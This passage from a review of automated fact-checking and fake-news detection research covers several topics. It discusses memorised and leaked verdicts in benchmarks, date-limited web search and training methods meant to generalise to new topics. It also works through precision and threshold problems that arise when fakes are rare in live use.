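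*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent test with much stronger models. Its benchmark has 25,000 claims, many with images or videos, from 104 fact-checking organisations, and gains new ones every quarter. Models rate each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (sound), and the main measure is the average squared error. Rating a false claim 1 instead of −1 gives a squared error of 2² = 4, while answering 0, for "not enough information", gives about 1.

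They ran eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without web search on claims from 2020 to early 2026. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before a model's cutoff to above 0.8 on later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. A program that always answered 0 would have an error of about 1, so the models lost about half of their average advantage over it. The error also rose on claims without images or videos, so the growing share of videos does not explain the increase.

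The rise reflects more than leaked verdicts, because a model tested on events after its cutoff has seen neither the fact-checks nor the ordinary news coverage of them. Using that coverage would have been legitimate. But a live system that judges today's claim from memory also lacks both, so the score on later claims is the relevant one for its users.

Lu and Setiawan (2026) looked for memorised outcomes more directly in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*. They used AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims with evidence from the web, but at first withheld the evidence. Qwen3-14B judged 2,554 claims as written, then judged them again with placeholders for names, places, dates and similar details. The share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42 to 13 per cent. Accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 67.8 per cent, because most of the claims are false and the model answered "false" more often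 when it saw placeholders. For the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, the probability it gave to "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

Hiding the names also removes information that anyone would need to check a claim. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims. GPT-2-XL accepted more true claims without the names (69 per cent) than with them (39 per cent). They conclude that memory explains most of the fall in the share of true claims Qwen accepted. The comparison is weak because GPT-2-XL was less accurate, even on the original claims, than a program that always answered "false". A more capable model with no memory of 2020 might also have accepted fewer true claims without the names.

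Telling a model to ignore what it knows cannot replace comparing its results on articles from before and after its training cutoff. In *Too Good to Be True?*, Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo gave four models from 2024 this instruction and asked them to judge 184 news articles by style and coherence alone. All four identified at least 94 per cent of the fake articles, but GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 classified fewer than 40 per cent of the true ones as true. Llama 3.1-70B classified 92.9 per cent of all the articles correctly. The researchers read some of the explanations to check that the models had followed the instruction, but an explanation may not show how a model reached its answer. They did not compare results from before and after the cutoffs, so Llama's score could come from style, memory or both.

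### When the search finds the fact-check

Web search can give a model recent information it lacks, but it can also give it a fact-checker's verdict on the claim being tested. Suppose a post appears on 1 March and PolitiFact rates it false on 10 March. A researcher who later searches for the post's wording will probably find PolitiFact's article and other sites' reports of it, none of which would have been available to a system checking the post on 2 March.

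In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) measured this leak in MultiFC, a collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with evidence from Google searches. They searched the evidence automatically for fact-checkers' web addresses and for phrases that reveal a verdict, and found leaks for 69.7 per cent of 16,244 misinformation claims. The true share is probably nearer 77 per cent, because hand checks found leaks for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones. Blocking fact-checkers' own sites would not remove every leak, because other sites repeat their verdicts. One leak came from a Pinterest page that called a story about the singer Merle Haggard's estate fake news.

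Glockner and colleagues then trained BERT on claims and evidence from MultiFC. On PolitiFact claims, which are labelled with several grades of truth, it was right 59.3 per cent of the time when the evidence contained a detected leak and 25.9 per cent when it did not. The gap was smaller on Snopes claims (68.7 against 57.2 per cent), where most labels are "false" and a model can do well by guessing "false". These gaps might partly reflect different kinds of claim in the leaked and unleaked groups, but the researchers also confirmed the effect by giving BERT both leaked and unleaked evidence for the same claims.

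Glockner and colleagues recommend using existing fact-checks when an old claim resurfaces, but a score obtained this way doesn't measure how well a system handles new claims. They reviewed ten datasets of real-world misinformation and found none whose evidence was both free of leaks and sufficient to settle the claims. They rated the evidence in LIAR-PLUS, which includes PolitiFact's explanations, as sufficient but leaked.

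Leaks may also explain why some systems seem to work without the claim. In *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained four models on claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, giving them the claim, the evidence or both. These are BERT's F1 scores, averaged over both classes.

| Input | Trained and tested on PolitiFact | Trained and tested on Snopes | Trained on Snopes, tested on PolitiFact | Trained on PolitiFact, tested on Snopes |
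|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.626 | 0.623 | 0.511 | 0.535 |
| Evidence only | 0.641 | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.544 |
| Claim and evidence | 0.653 | 0.671 | 0.493 | 0.557 |

Adding the claim to the evidence raised BERT's score by only about a point when it was trained and tested on the same site. The other three models gained between one and three points. A system that compares a claim with evidence should do much worse without the claim, so these models were probably relying on clues in the evidence. Search snippets often repeat the claim, so the models may have done some real comparison even when the claim wasn't given separately. But most of what they learned did not carry over from one fact-checking site to the other.

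Glockner and colleagues' results suggest that leaked verdicts are a major source of such clues. When they gave BERT only the evidence, its accuracy was 59.2 per cent on PolitiFact claims with a detected leak and 23.0 per cent on those without one.

### Limiting the search by date

A fair test gives a system only what a fact-checker could have read when the claim appeared. This restriction can change the right answer as well as the score. Lu and Setiawan give the example of posts that said COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed these posts in April 2020 but allowed them again in May 2021, after the hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention.

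Dating the evidence is difficult. Lu and Setiawan found a reliable publication date for only about 40 per cent of the evidence items in AVeriTeC. For most of the others, they had only the date on which an archive saved the page. A page archived before the claim was made must already have existed, but a page archived afterwards could have been published before or after the claim. Search engines' date filters don't solve the problem either. Lu and Setiawan cite a 2026 study by El Lahib and colleagues in which the filters still returned pages published after the cutoff.

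They discarded everything they could not place before the claim and compared Qwen3-14B's accuracy with and without this limit.

| Claims in AVeriTeC | Number | Evidence from before the claim only | All evidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence known to predate the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some evidence known to predate it | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

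The date limit therefore lowered the score by 6.3 points overall, but much of this drop came from cases where the model had no evidence at all. Where it had some evidence both with and without the limit, the drop was 3.1 points. Lu and Setiawan treat this as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because their filter also removed old pages that they could not date. However, they had removed evidence from fact-checking sites in both conditions, so hindsight could inflate scores more on a benchmark that keeps those sites.

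On QuanTemp++, another set of fact-checked claims, the date limit changed accuracy by only 0.05 points. About 91 per cent of the evidence the model received already passed the date filter. How much a date limit lowers accuracy therefore depends heavily on how a benchmark's compilers gathered their evidence.

Some of the missing evidence may never have existed. Glockner and colleagues studied how fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims and found that the fact-checkers had direct counter-evidence for only 20. In 49 cases, they had to trace the claim to its source and show that the source was unreliable or did not support it. One false claim said that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. No newspaper would have reported beforehand that making the vaccines would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers instead showed that the claim wrongly assumed the vaccines used squalene,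 a substance from sharks. A search for text that contradicts the claim would miss this kind of evidence, even if every result were dated correctly.

Date-limited search can still help strong models a lot. Rothermel and colleagues tested their models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, after every model's cutoff, and required the search to exclude anything published after the claim. Accuracy here is the share of ratings that fall in the correct band (negative, uncertain or positive).

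| Model | Error without search | Error with search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.887 | 0.318 | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 45.3% | 59.6% |

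Search cut the error of the first four models by about half or more, but GPT-4o's error rose slightly. Without search, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error even though both Gemini models were more accurate, presumably because its ratings were more cautious, so it made fewer heavily penalized mistakes. No model's error fell to 0.1, the level Rothermel and colleagues consider acceptable for fact-checking.

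Several models also leaned towards calling claims false. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.049 on false or misleading claims and 1.210 on sound ones. Search reduced its error on sound claims to 0.643. Fact-checkers rarely publish verdicts on sound claims, so the compilers had language models write corrected versions of false ones to make up half of the benchmark. The wording of these rewritten claims could have given models a shortcut. In a check on a sample, Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on original and rewritten sound claims, while GPT-5.2 did somewhat better on the rewritten ones.

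### When evidence lowers the score

Retrieval can also make a system worse. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues compared nine systems on four datasets in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026). AVeriTeC covers general claims, SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts, and the other two concern the climate. ClimateCheck pairs social media posts with a library of 394,269 scientific abstracts, and ClimateFEVER uses passages from Wikipedia. AIC CTU and Sanctuary are complete fact-checking systems that came first and second in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC. The scores are F1 averaged over all labels, including "not enough information".

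| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Word counts, claim only | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with retrieved evidence | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| Sanctuary | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

Sanctuary was the best system on SciFact but no better than guessing on ClimateCheck, where a word-count model given only the claim scored 59.5. The word-count model had an advantage because it was trained on other ClimateCheck claims, while both competition systems were designed for AVeriTeC. The word-count model's score also suggests that the wording of ClimateCheck's claims reveals much of the label, so its lead may come from a shortcut.

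A fairer comparison gives the same model the same prompt with and without evidence. On ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 19.4 points and of the 8B version by 24.4. On AVeriTeC, it raised their accuracy by 6.8 and 21.6 points, respectively. The informal posts in ClimateCheck share few words with scientific abstracts, so the search often missed relevant abstracts. Usmanova and colleagues repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, which also did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

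When they replaced the retrieved documents with evidence that human annotators chose, the Llama models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets. They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but those on ClimateCheck are less clear. Llama 70B scored 34.5 per cent there with retrieved evidence, and the human-chosen evidence added 15 points. If that gain was measured from a baseline near 34.5 per cent, the model reached roughly 50 per cent with human-chosen evidence, below the 53.9 per cent it scored with no evidence.

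The scoring may be part of the explanation. A model that receives an irrelevant abstract and answers "not enough information" has judged the abstract correctly, but the answer counts as wrong if the annotators had a relevant one and chose "supports". The labels are also uncertain. Two language models reviewed 40 of the systems' apparent errors, and both judged 38 per cent to be labelling mistakes or debatable cases. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat differences of less than about five points as noise.

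## Training methods meant to carry over to new topics and sources

Web search gives a language model facts that a text-only classifier lacks, but it doesn't fix a trained classifier that relies on the wrong clues. Researchers have tried to fix such classifiers by changing their training, their inputs, or when they give an answer.

### Hiding the event

A rumour classifier can learn that posts about Paul Walker are true. To discourage this, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *EANN*, trained three neural networks together. An extractor turns a post's text and image into a list of numbers. A detector uses these numbers to predict whether the post is fake, while a discriminator uses them to guess which event the post is about. Each of the two predictions has its own loss, averaged over the training posts:

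*D* = −average of [*y* log *P* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *P*)]

*E* = −average of log *Q*

*P* is the probability the detector gives to "fake", *y* is 1 for a fake post and 0 for a real one, and *Q* is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct event. Training adjusts the detector to lower *D* and the discriminator to lower *E*. It adjusts the extractor to lower *D* − λ*E*, that is, to make fakes easier to detect and events harder to recognise. The constant λ is the weight given to hiding the event, and Wang and colleagues set it to 1.

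Suppose there are ten equally common events. If the extractor's numbers contain no information about the event, *Q* is 0.1 and the post adds 2.30 to the event loss. If they preserve Walker's name, *Q* might rise to 0.9, and the post adds only 0.11. Keeping the name therefore lowers the event loss, which the extractor is trained to raise, by about 2.2. If the name raises the detector's probability for the correct label from 0.6 to 0.95, it lowers *D* by only 0.46, so training pushes the extractor to drop the name.

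Wang and colleagues tested the system on Twitter and Weibo posts. No event appeared in both the training and test data, so the test is a fair imitation of classifying posts about a new event. Adding the discriminator raised accuracy from 64.8 to 71.5 per cent on Twitter and from 79.5 to 82.7 per cent on Weibo. The system uses the discriminator only during training, so it can classify live posts without event labels.

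The Weibo score may still depend on a shortcut, because all the real posts come from established news outlets, as in the original Weibo dataset. An outlet's house style appears in its posts about every event, so it barely helps the discriminator identify the event, and training does little to make the extractor drop it.

The method can also remove information the classifier needs. If all posts about an event have the same label, as with the 80 tweets about Walker, numbers that can't be used to identify the event can't be used to predict the label either. Training the extractor then requires a compromise between the two losses.

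### Discounting names

In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) focused on the names of people, places and organisations. In their Weibo data, 97 per cent of the posts from 2010 to 2017 that named Donald Trump were real, but only 33 per cent of those from 2018 were. A classifier trained on the earlier posts could learn to treat his name as a sign of real news.

In their causal diagram, the names affect the label both directly and through the whole content. They want to remove the direct path and keep the one through the content, because content includes more lasting clues such as style and emotion.

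To do this, they train one model on the names alone and another on the full text. If *r*ₑ is the score from the names and *r*ₚ the score from the full text, the probability of "fake" during training is

*ŷ* = σ(0.8*r*ₚ + 0.2*r*ₑ)

where σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^−*s*) converts a score into a probability. When the system classifies new posts, they drop the names model and use σ(*r*ₚ).

For example, suppose the names model has learned to give Trump a score of −4, a strong sign of real news, and the text model still gives a real post about him a neutral 0. The combined probability of "fake" is then 31 per cent instead of 50. Because the names already explain part of the label, training pushes the text model less strongly to learn the same association. The text model still receives the names, so the method reduces its reliance on them but does not rule it out.

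Zhu and colleagues trained five classifiers on news up to 2017 and tested them on news from 2018, with and without this method. BiGRU is a neural network that processes text in both directions, and BERT-Emo adds measures of emotion to BERT. MDFEND, described below, combines several specialised networks. The scores are F1 averaged over both classes.

| Classifier | Weibo | Weibo, names discounted | GossipCop | GossipCop, names discounted |
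|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 0.717 | 0.732 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| EANN | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| BERT | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.787 | 0.797 |
| MDFEND | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| BERT-Emo | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.801 |

The average gain was 1.7 points on Weibo and 0.8 on GossipCop. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to length, since GossipCop's articles are about five times as long and contain more clues besides names. Some of the gain may also come from an extra training step in which they randomly deleted or masked words and names.

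The split is chronological, but the validation data come from the same later period as the test data. Zhu and colleagues used the validation data to decide when to stop training, which a developer could not do with news that has not been published yet. Both versions of each classifier had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but their scores may be too high.

They also ran a test much closer to live use, on ten months of data from their own detection system, with 774 fake items and 30,977 real ones. Business rules prevented them from publishing absolute scores, so they report only relative changes. F1 for the fake class rose by 1.1 to 6.5 per cent, depending on the classifier. A 6.5 per cent rise could mean going from 0.20 to 0.21 or from 0.60 to 0.64, so the figures do not show whether the system was good enough to rely on. The company nevertheless deployed the best version,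 which handles thousands of suspicious items a day.

### Forecasting the next quarter's topics

Some topics recur on a schedule. In China, for example, news about the college entrance exam peaks in the second quarter of each year. In *Learn over Past, Evolve for Future*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) use such patterns to decide which old articles should count most in training.

Their system first groups similar articles into topics and calculates each topic's share of the news in every past quarter. A forecasting program then fits a long-term trend and a seasonal pattern to these shares and predicts the next one. Articles on topics that should grow get a weight above 1, and articles on fading topics get a weight below 1, within limits of 0.3 and 2. Topics without a regular pattern keep a weight of 1. Training minimises the weighted loss

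*L* = (1/*N*) Σ *w*ᵢ ℓ(*ŷ*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction on article *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight of its topic. An article with a weight of 2 has the same effect as two copies of it.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Chinese news from each quarter of 2020. For each test, they trained on everything up to two quarters earlier and used the quarter in between for validation, as a developer could. They also tested a version of EANN built on BERT that used the publication year in place of the event. The scores are again F1 averaged over both classes.

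| Test period | BERT | BERT, year hidden (EANN) | BERT, topics forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 0.834 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| April–June | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.901 |
| July–September | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| October–December | 0.846 | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.875 |

Forecasting raised the average by 1.2 points, but nearly two-thirds of that gain came from the last quarter. The EANN version did slightly worse than plain BERT in three of the four quarters. Giving more weight to the most recent quarter, or to the same quarter in earlier years, did not help on average.

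The order of training and testing is realistic, but the mix of articles is not, because Hu and colleagues discarded articles until each quarter had equal numbers of fake and real ones. The original data contained far more of one class than the other.

They acknowledge that the method can hardly predict events on new topics. For instance, counts up to December 2019 could not have forecast the surge of news about infectious disease in early 2020. In this test, though, plain BERT scored higher on new topics (0.873) than on topics that had appeared in training (0.843), so new topics were not the main difficulty.

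### Sending each subject to a specialist

The same word can be a useful clue in health news and a misleading one in military news. MDFEND, which Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *MDFEND*, designed for this problem, has several small networks called experts, and a "gate" that decides how much each one counts. If *r*ᵢ is the output of expert *i*, the system classifies a post from the weighted sum

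*v* = Σ *a*ᵢ *r*ᵢ

The gate computes the weights *a*ᵢ, which add up to 1, from the post's text and its domain (subject area). The test dataset, Weibo21, has 9,128 posts in nine domains, including health, finance and disasters. Overall F1 was 0.914 for MDFEND, 0.898 for EANN and 0.880 for BERT. Nan and colleagues did not fine-tune BERT's internal layers, which probably lowered its score.

All nine domains appear in training, so the test measures how well MDFEND handles a known mixture of subjects but not how well it would handle a new subject.

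The system also needs each post's domain as input. For Weibo21, ten human experts labelled every post independently and discussed it when too few of them agreed. A live post has no such label, so another program would have to predict it, and a wrong prediction could lead the system to give the most weight to the wrong expert networks.

The domain also hints at the label, as the subject field does in ISOT, though it is a far weaker clue. About 76 per cent of Weibo21's posts on disasters are fake, compared with 27 per cent of those on finance. A program that gave every post the more common label in its domain would be right for 62 per cent of the posts, while one that always answered "real" would be right for 51 per cent.

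Zhu and colleagues used the publication year as MDFEND's domain label in their tests on later news. On Weibo, MDFEND had the lowest score of their five classifiers. None of its training posts had the label 2018, so training could not adjust the gate for that label.

Some later designs don't need an exact domain label. *FuDFEND* (2022) gives the gate a fuzzy label, so a post can belong partly to several subjects. MERMAID, which beat DeBERTa on most of the left-out datasets in the ten-dataset comparison, chooses its experts from the content alone, so it can handle posts without a domain label. *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks Using Domain-Gated Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies the mixture-of-experts approach to Persian and uses EANN and MDFEND as baselines.

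### Declining to answer

*Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection* (Suprem and Pu, 2022) proposes KMeans-Proxy, which identifies items unlike the training data so that the classifier can leave them for someone else to label.

The method clusters the training items of each class by the classifier's internal representation of them and records the centre of each cluster. For a new item, it finds the nearest centre. It withholds the classifier's prediction if that centre has a different label or if the item lies too far from it.

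Suprem and Pu used nine datasets, many of them about COVID-19. Their abstract reports gains of 0.1 to 0.2 in F1, but the results vary more widely. A model fine-tuned on CoAID, a set of COVID-19 news summaries, scored 0.97 on CoAID and an average of 0.60 on the other eight datasets. With KMeans-Proxy, the average rose to 0.66. Four of the eight scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, and the other four changed by −0.03 to +0.02. One of the largest gains was for a model trained on a set of rumours, whose score on CoAID rose from 0.40 to 0.76.

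An accuracy gain is less useful when a classifier achieves it by leaving some items unanswered than when it answers every item. Suppose a classifier is right on 550 of 1,000 items. If it gives no answer on 600 and is right on 272 of the remaining 400, its accuracy rises from 55 to 68 per cent, but someone still has to check the other 600. Many of those would probably concern new topics or sources, where a platform most needs help.

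Letting a classifier decline to answer also offers little protection when it has learned a shortcut. A false story in Reuters' style would probably lie close to the genuine Reuters articles in the representation of a classifier trained on ISOT. The nearest centre would then be the one for real news, which would match the classifier's prediction, so the classifier would label the story real instead of declining.

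Suprem and Pu also tested whether training only the final layer, and leaving the pretrained network unchanged, would preserve more general knowledge. It did for some pairs of datasets, but across all 72 combinations of training dataset and unfamiliar test dataset, average F1 was about 0.50 with this method and 0.55 with full fine-tuning.

### Choosing other features

In a 2025 study, Hoy and Koulouri looked for inputs that depend less on particular words. They combined measures of style, such as exclamation marks and words in capitals, with the numbers of advertisements, external links, Facebook links and Twitter links on the web page. They reasoned that people often publish fake news to earn money from advertising and sharing.

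They trained their models on about 21,000 articles from the 2020 and 2021 NELA releases, in which each article takes its publisher's label. They tested the models on pages shared on Facebook that fact-checkers had labelled individually, half of them fake and half true. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models.

| Model and input | NELA | Facebook pages |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, word counts | 0.99 | 0.70 |
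| BERT, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA (1 billion weights), fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Boosted trees, style | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Boosted trees, style and page features | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The best model with page features beat the best word-count model by 5 points. Part of this lead may be luck, because Hoy and Koulouri tried 60 combinations of style features and algorithms but only 27 combinations of word-based features and algorithms. Average accuracy on the Facebook pages across all combinations was 0.65 for words, 0.66 for style and 0.68 for style with page features. The page features therefore seem to help a little, while style alone is hardly better than words.

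A smaller set of 33 features reached 0.76. However, Hoy and Koulouri chose these features partly because they were useful on a sample of the Facebook pages, so the test data influenced the model's design.

This test is closer to live use than most because it moves from publisher-level labels to verdicts on individual pages. The features would exist for any new page, but not for a post without a link. They still give clues about the kind of site that published the story, and a publisher could change them by showing fewer advertisements.

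In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) added more interpretable features. Their "neurosymbolic" model combines a numerical summary of an article's words with its genre, its topic and counts of 23 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language and exaggeration. Other classifiers supply the genre, topic and counts. The data are English articles about the war in Ukraine, from propaganda sites and mainstream newspapers.

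They tested the model on a random split and on three splits in which the mainstream test articles came from different outlets. One of these three splits also changed the propaganda sites, while the other two selected the newspapers by political leaning or credibility. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of a text-only version and of a baseline that always gives the same answer.

| Split | Full model | Text only | Always "propaganda" |
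|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.08% | 79.45% | 79.45% |
| New sources | 79.45% | 20.54% | 79.45% |
| New political leaning | 69.86% | 79.45% | 79.45% |
| New level of credibility | 79.45% | 20.54% | 79.45% |

Faye and colleagues conclude that the added features make the model more robust, because its average accuracy is about 27 points higher than the text-only version's. But the text-only scores match those of a model that gives every article in a split the same label, "propaganda" in two splits and "mainstream" in the other two. The full model never beats a program that labels every article "propaganda", in either accuracy or F1.

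The model's score of 78 per cent on the random split also suggests a fault in training. Earlier work by the same group had classified these articles with 98.5 per cent accuracy from TF-IDF word weights, so the model missed differences that were easy to find. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether genre and persuasion techniques help with new sources.

### How the gains compare with the losses

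Most of these gains are small compared with the losses they are meant to offset. Where a study did not measure the loss, the table uses a figure from other research on a similar change.

| Method | Gain | Loss for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the event | 3 to 7 points on new events | 26 to 46 points on new events in PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16 |
| Discounting names | 1.7 points on later Weibo posts | About 10 points between random and chronological splits |
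| Forecasting topics | 1.2 points on the next quarter | Not measured |
| Specialists (MDFEND) | 3.4 points over BERT on known domains | Not measured |
| Declining to answer | 7 points on accepted items, after training on CoAID | 37 points |
| Style and page features | 5 points over word counts | 29 points |

The gain from discounting names, declining to answer, or using style and page features is about a sixth of the loss in performance. The comparison is rough because the studies used different data and metrics. Kishi and colleagues gained 27 points by adding NELA-GT-2019, so more varied training data may help more than any of these methods, although shared publishers may explain some of that gain.

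The gains are small partly because training can remove a shortcut only if someone has identified it or it varies within the training data. EANN needs event labels, and the method for discounting names needs a program that finds names. Neither would reliably stop a classifier from relying on a photo credit that appears in fake stories about every event and person.

Even identifying the right shortcut may not be enough. Suppose a developer trained EANN on ISOT and had the discriminator guess the publisher instead of the event. Because of the same identifiability problem, an extractor that completely hid whether an article came from Reuters would also hide its label.

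When a collection has many publishers in each class, a classifier can learn to ignore one unreliable site's distinctive footer if the other unreliable sites don't have it. But if all the unreliable sites in the collection carry many advertisements and all the reliable ones carry few, the classifier can still learn to treat advertising as a sign of unreliability. It may then wrongly flag an accurate story from a small newspaper that depends on advertisements.

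## From test score to live use: rare fakes, late labels and missing fields

Even cross-dataset tests use labelled items, whereas a classifier in live use receives unlabelled ones. Few of these may be fake, and some of the fields the classifier was trained on may be empty. Researchers seldom test under these conditions. Xiao and Mayer, who examined the methods of 87 of their 248 papers in depth, found that fewer than 10 per cent of all the methods had been tested on current data and fewer than 5 per cent in real time. The two projects that classified websites in real time both did much worse than in their experiments, probably because most websites carry no news.

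Xiao and Mayer also reran three highly cited detectors whose code and data they could get. The first was the article classifier described earlier, which could not distinguish genuine news stories from altered ones. The second, TrollMagnifier, looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. Of the six counts it uses to measure an account's overlap with those trolls, only the count of comments on the same posts consistently gave an accuracy above 60 per cent. The third, by Baly and colleagues, rates whole news sites using their articles, Wikipedia pages, social media accounts and web traffic. On 11 of 12 test sets, the articles and Wikipedia pages alone did about as well as all the inputs together. Only the article classifier could run on current data, because the other two lacked the necessary account names or code.

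The published tasks also differ from what online services need. Most detectors look for indirect signs of falsehood, such as emotional language or an account's connections. Services still rely mainly on user reports and human moderators, and use software to find copies of posts that people have already judged. Papers on checking claims often cite the slowness of manual work as their motive, yet Xiao and Mayer found only one that reported a real-time test.

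### Precision when fakes are rare

If π is the base rate, *r* is recall and *a* is the share of real articles that a classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*a*)

On the random split of ISOT, Verma's selected word-count model caught 3,536 of 3,580 fakes (*r* = 0.988) and flagged 24 of 4,186 real articles (*a* = 0.0057). Suppose it kept these error rates on 100,000 live articles, of which 1,000 were fake. It would catch 988 fakes and flag 568 real articles, so its precision would be about 64 per cent, compared with 99 per cent on the test set.

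On new topics, the same model caught 95 per cent of fakes and flagged about 5.5 per cent of real articles. In the same stream, it would catch 950 fakes and flag about 5,400 real articles, for a precision of 15 per cent. Its accuracy would be about 94.5 per cent, lower than the 99 per cent a program would get by flagging nothing.

| Share of fakes | Precision at random-split error rates | Precision at new-topic error rates |
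|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99% | 92% |
| 10% | 95% | 66% |
| 2% | 78% | 26% |
| 1% | 64% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 2% |

If 1 per cent of articles were fake and recall stayed the same, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 940 real articles and still reach 90 per cent precision. On new topics, it wrongly flagged one in 18.

Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what happens to flagged articles. Automatic removal would suppress nearly six real articles for every fake. But editors who read only the flagged articles would find about one fake in every seven, instead of one in every hundred, and would see 95 per cent of the fakes. Xiao and Mayer recommend more research on this kind of use, in which software brings urgent cases to human moderators. Even so, the classifier would flag almost 6,400 articles, far more than a fact-checking organisation could investigate.

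The true base rate of fake news is hard to establish. Xiao and Mayer report that Bozarth and colleagues' estimates for 2016 election news ranged from 2 to 40 per cent, depending on the reference list. At the new-topic error rates, the classifier's precision would be 26 per cent if 2 per cent of items were fake and 92 per cent if 40 per cent were. About 2.4 per cent of items were fake in the live system where Zhu and colleagues tested their method for discounting names. That may be higher than in an ordinary feed if the system mostly receives items that already look suspicious.

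*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) lists three reasons why prevalence estimates vary: researchers see only a sample of posts, annotators disagree, and the search keywords determine which posts enter the sample. It recalculates prevalence with different sets of keywords and simulated annotations to show how much the estimate could change. A developer could use both ends of such a range in the precision formula.

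The base rate also differs between users. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) cites critics who argue that researchers overestimate how common misinformation is and that exposure is concentrated in small fringe groups. If so, a classifier with the same error rates in two people's feeds could flag mostly fake posts in one and almost entirely real posts in the other.

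### Why the threshold is hard to reset

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the classifier flags an article. If only the base rate has changed, from π₀ in the benchmark to π₁ in live use, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

live odds = benchmark odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

ISOT's random test set has 46.1 per cent fakes. For a stream with 1 per cent fakes, the correction multiplies the odds that an article is fake by about 0.012. An article rated 50 per cent likely to be fake then has a 1.2 per cent probability of being fake, and only articles rated above 98.8 per cent are still more likely fake than real.

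This needs reliable probabilities and a known base rate, and it assumes that the articles in each class look the same as before, which was not true on new topics. The developer then needs labels from the live stream, but a random sample contains few fakes. At a base rate of 1 per cent, about ten of 1,000 articles would be fake, so each missed fake would lower the measured recall by about ten percentage points. To find 100 fakes, the developer would have to check about 10,000 articles.

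The labels also arrive late because, as Verhoeven and colleagues point out, experts often need context that does not exist while a story is emerging. By the time fact-checkers have ruled on enough stories to set a threshold, the topics in the news may have changed.

Using published fact-checks would save money, but fact-checkers choose what to check. If 80 per cent of the items they choose are fake, the classifier with new-topic error rates would have a precision of 99 per cent on those items and 15 per cent in the stream with 1 per cent fakes. A threshold that looks safe on the fact-checked items would be far too low for the stream. Automatic collection can narrow the selection further. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misinformation that involves images and other media, drew its claims from fact-checks with ClaimReview markup, a tag that lets software find them. Only 60 per cent of fact-checkers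 in a 2023 survey used the tag.

If experts check only the articles a classifier flags, their verdicts show how many flags are correct but not how many fakes the classifier misses. To estimate recall, they must also check some of the articles it passed. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017) proposes a related compromise for news that users flag, with an algorithm that sends a small selection to experts each day and uses their verdicts to estimate how accurate each user's flags are. It chooses some items to stop likely fakes and others mainly to learn about the users. This makes better use of scarce expert time, but it may still miss false stories that nobody flags.

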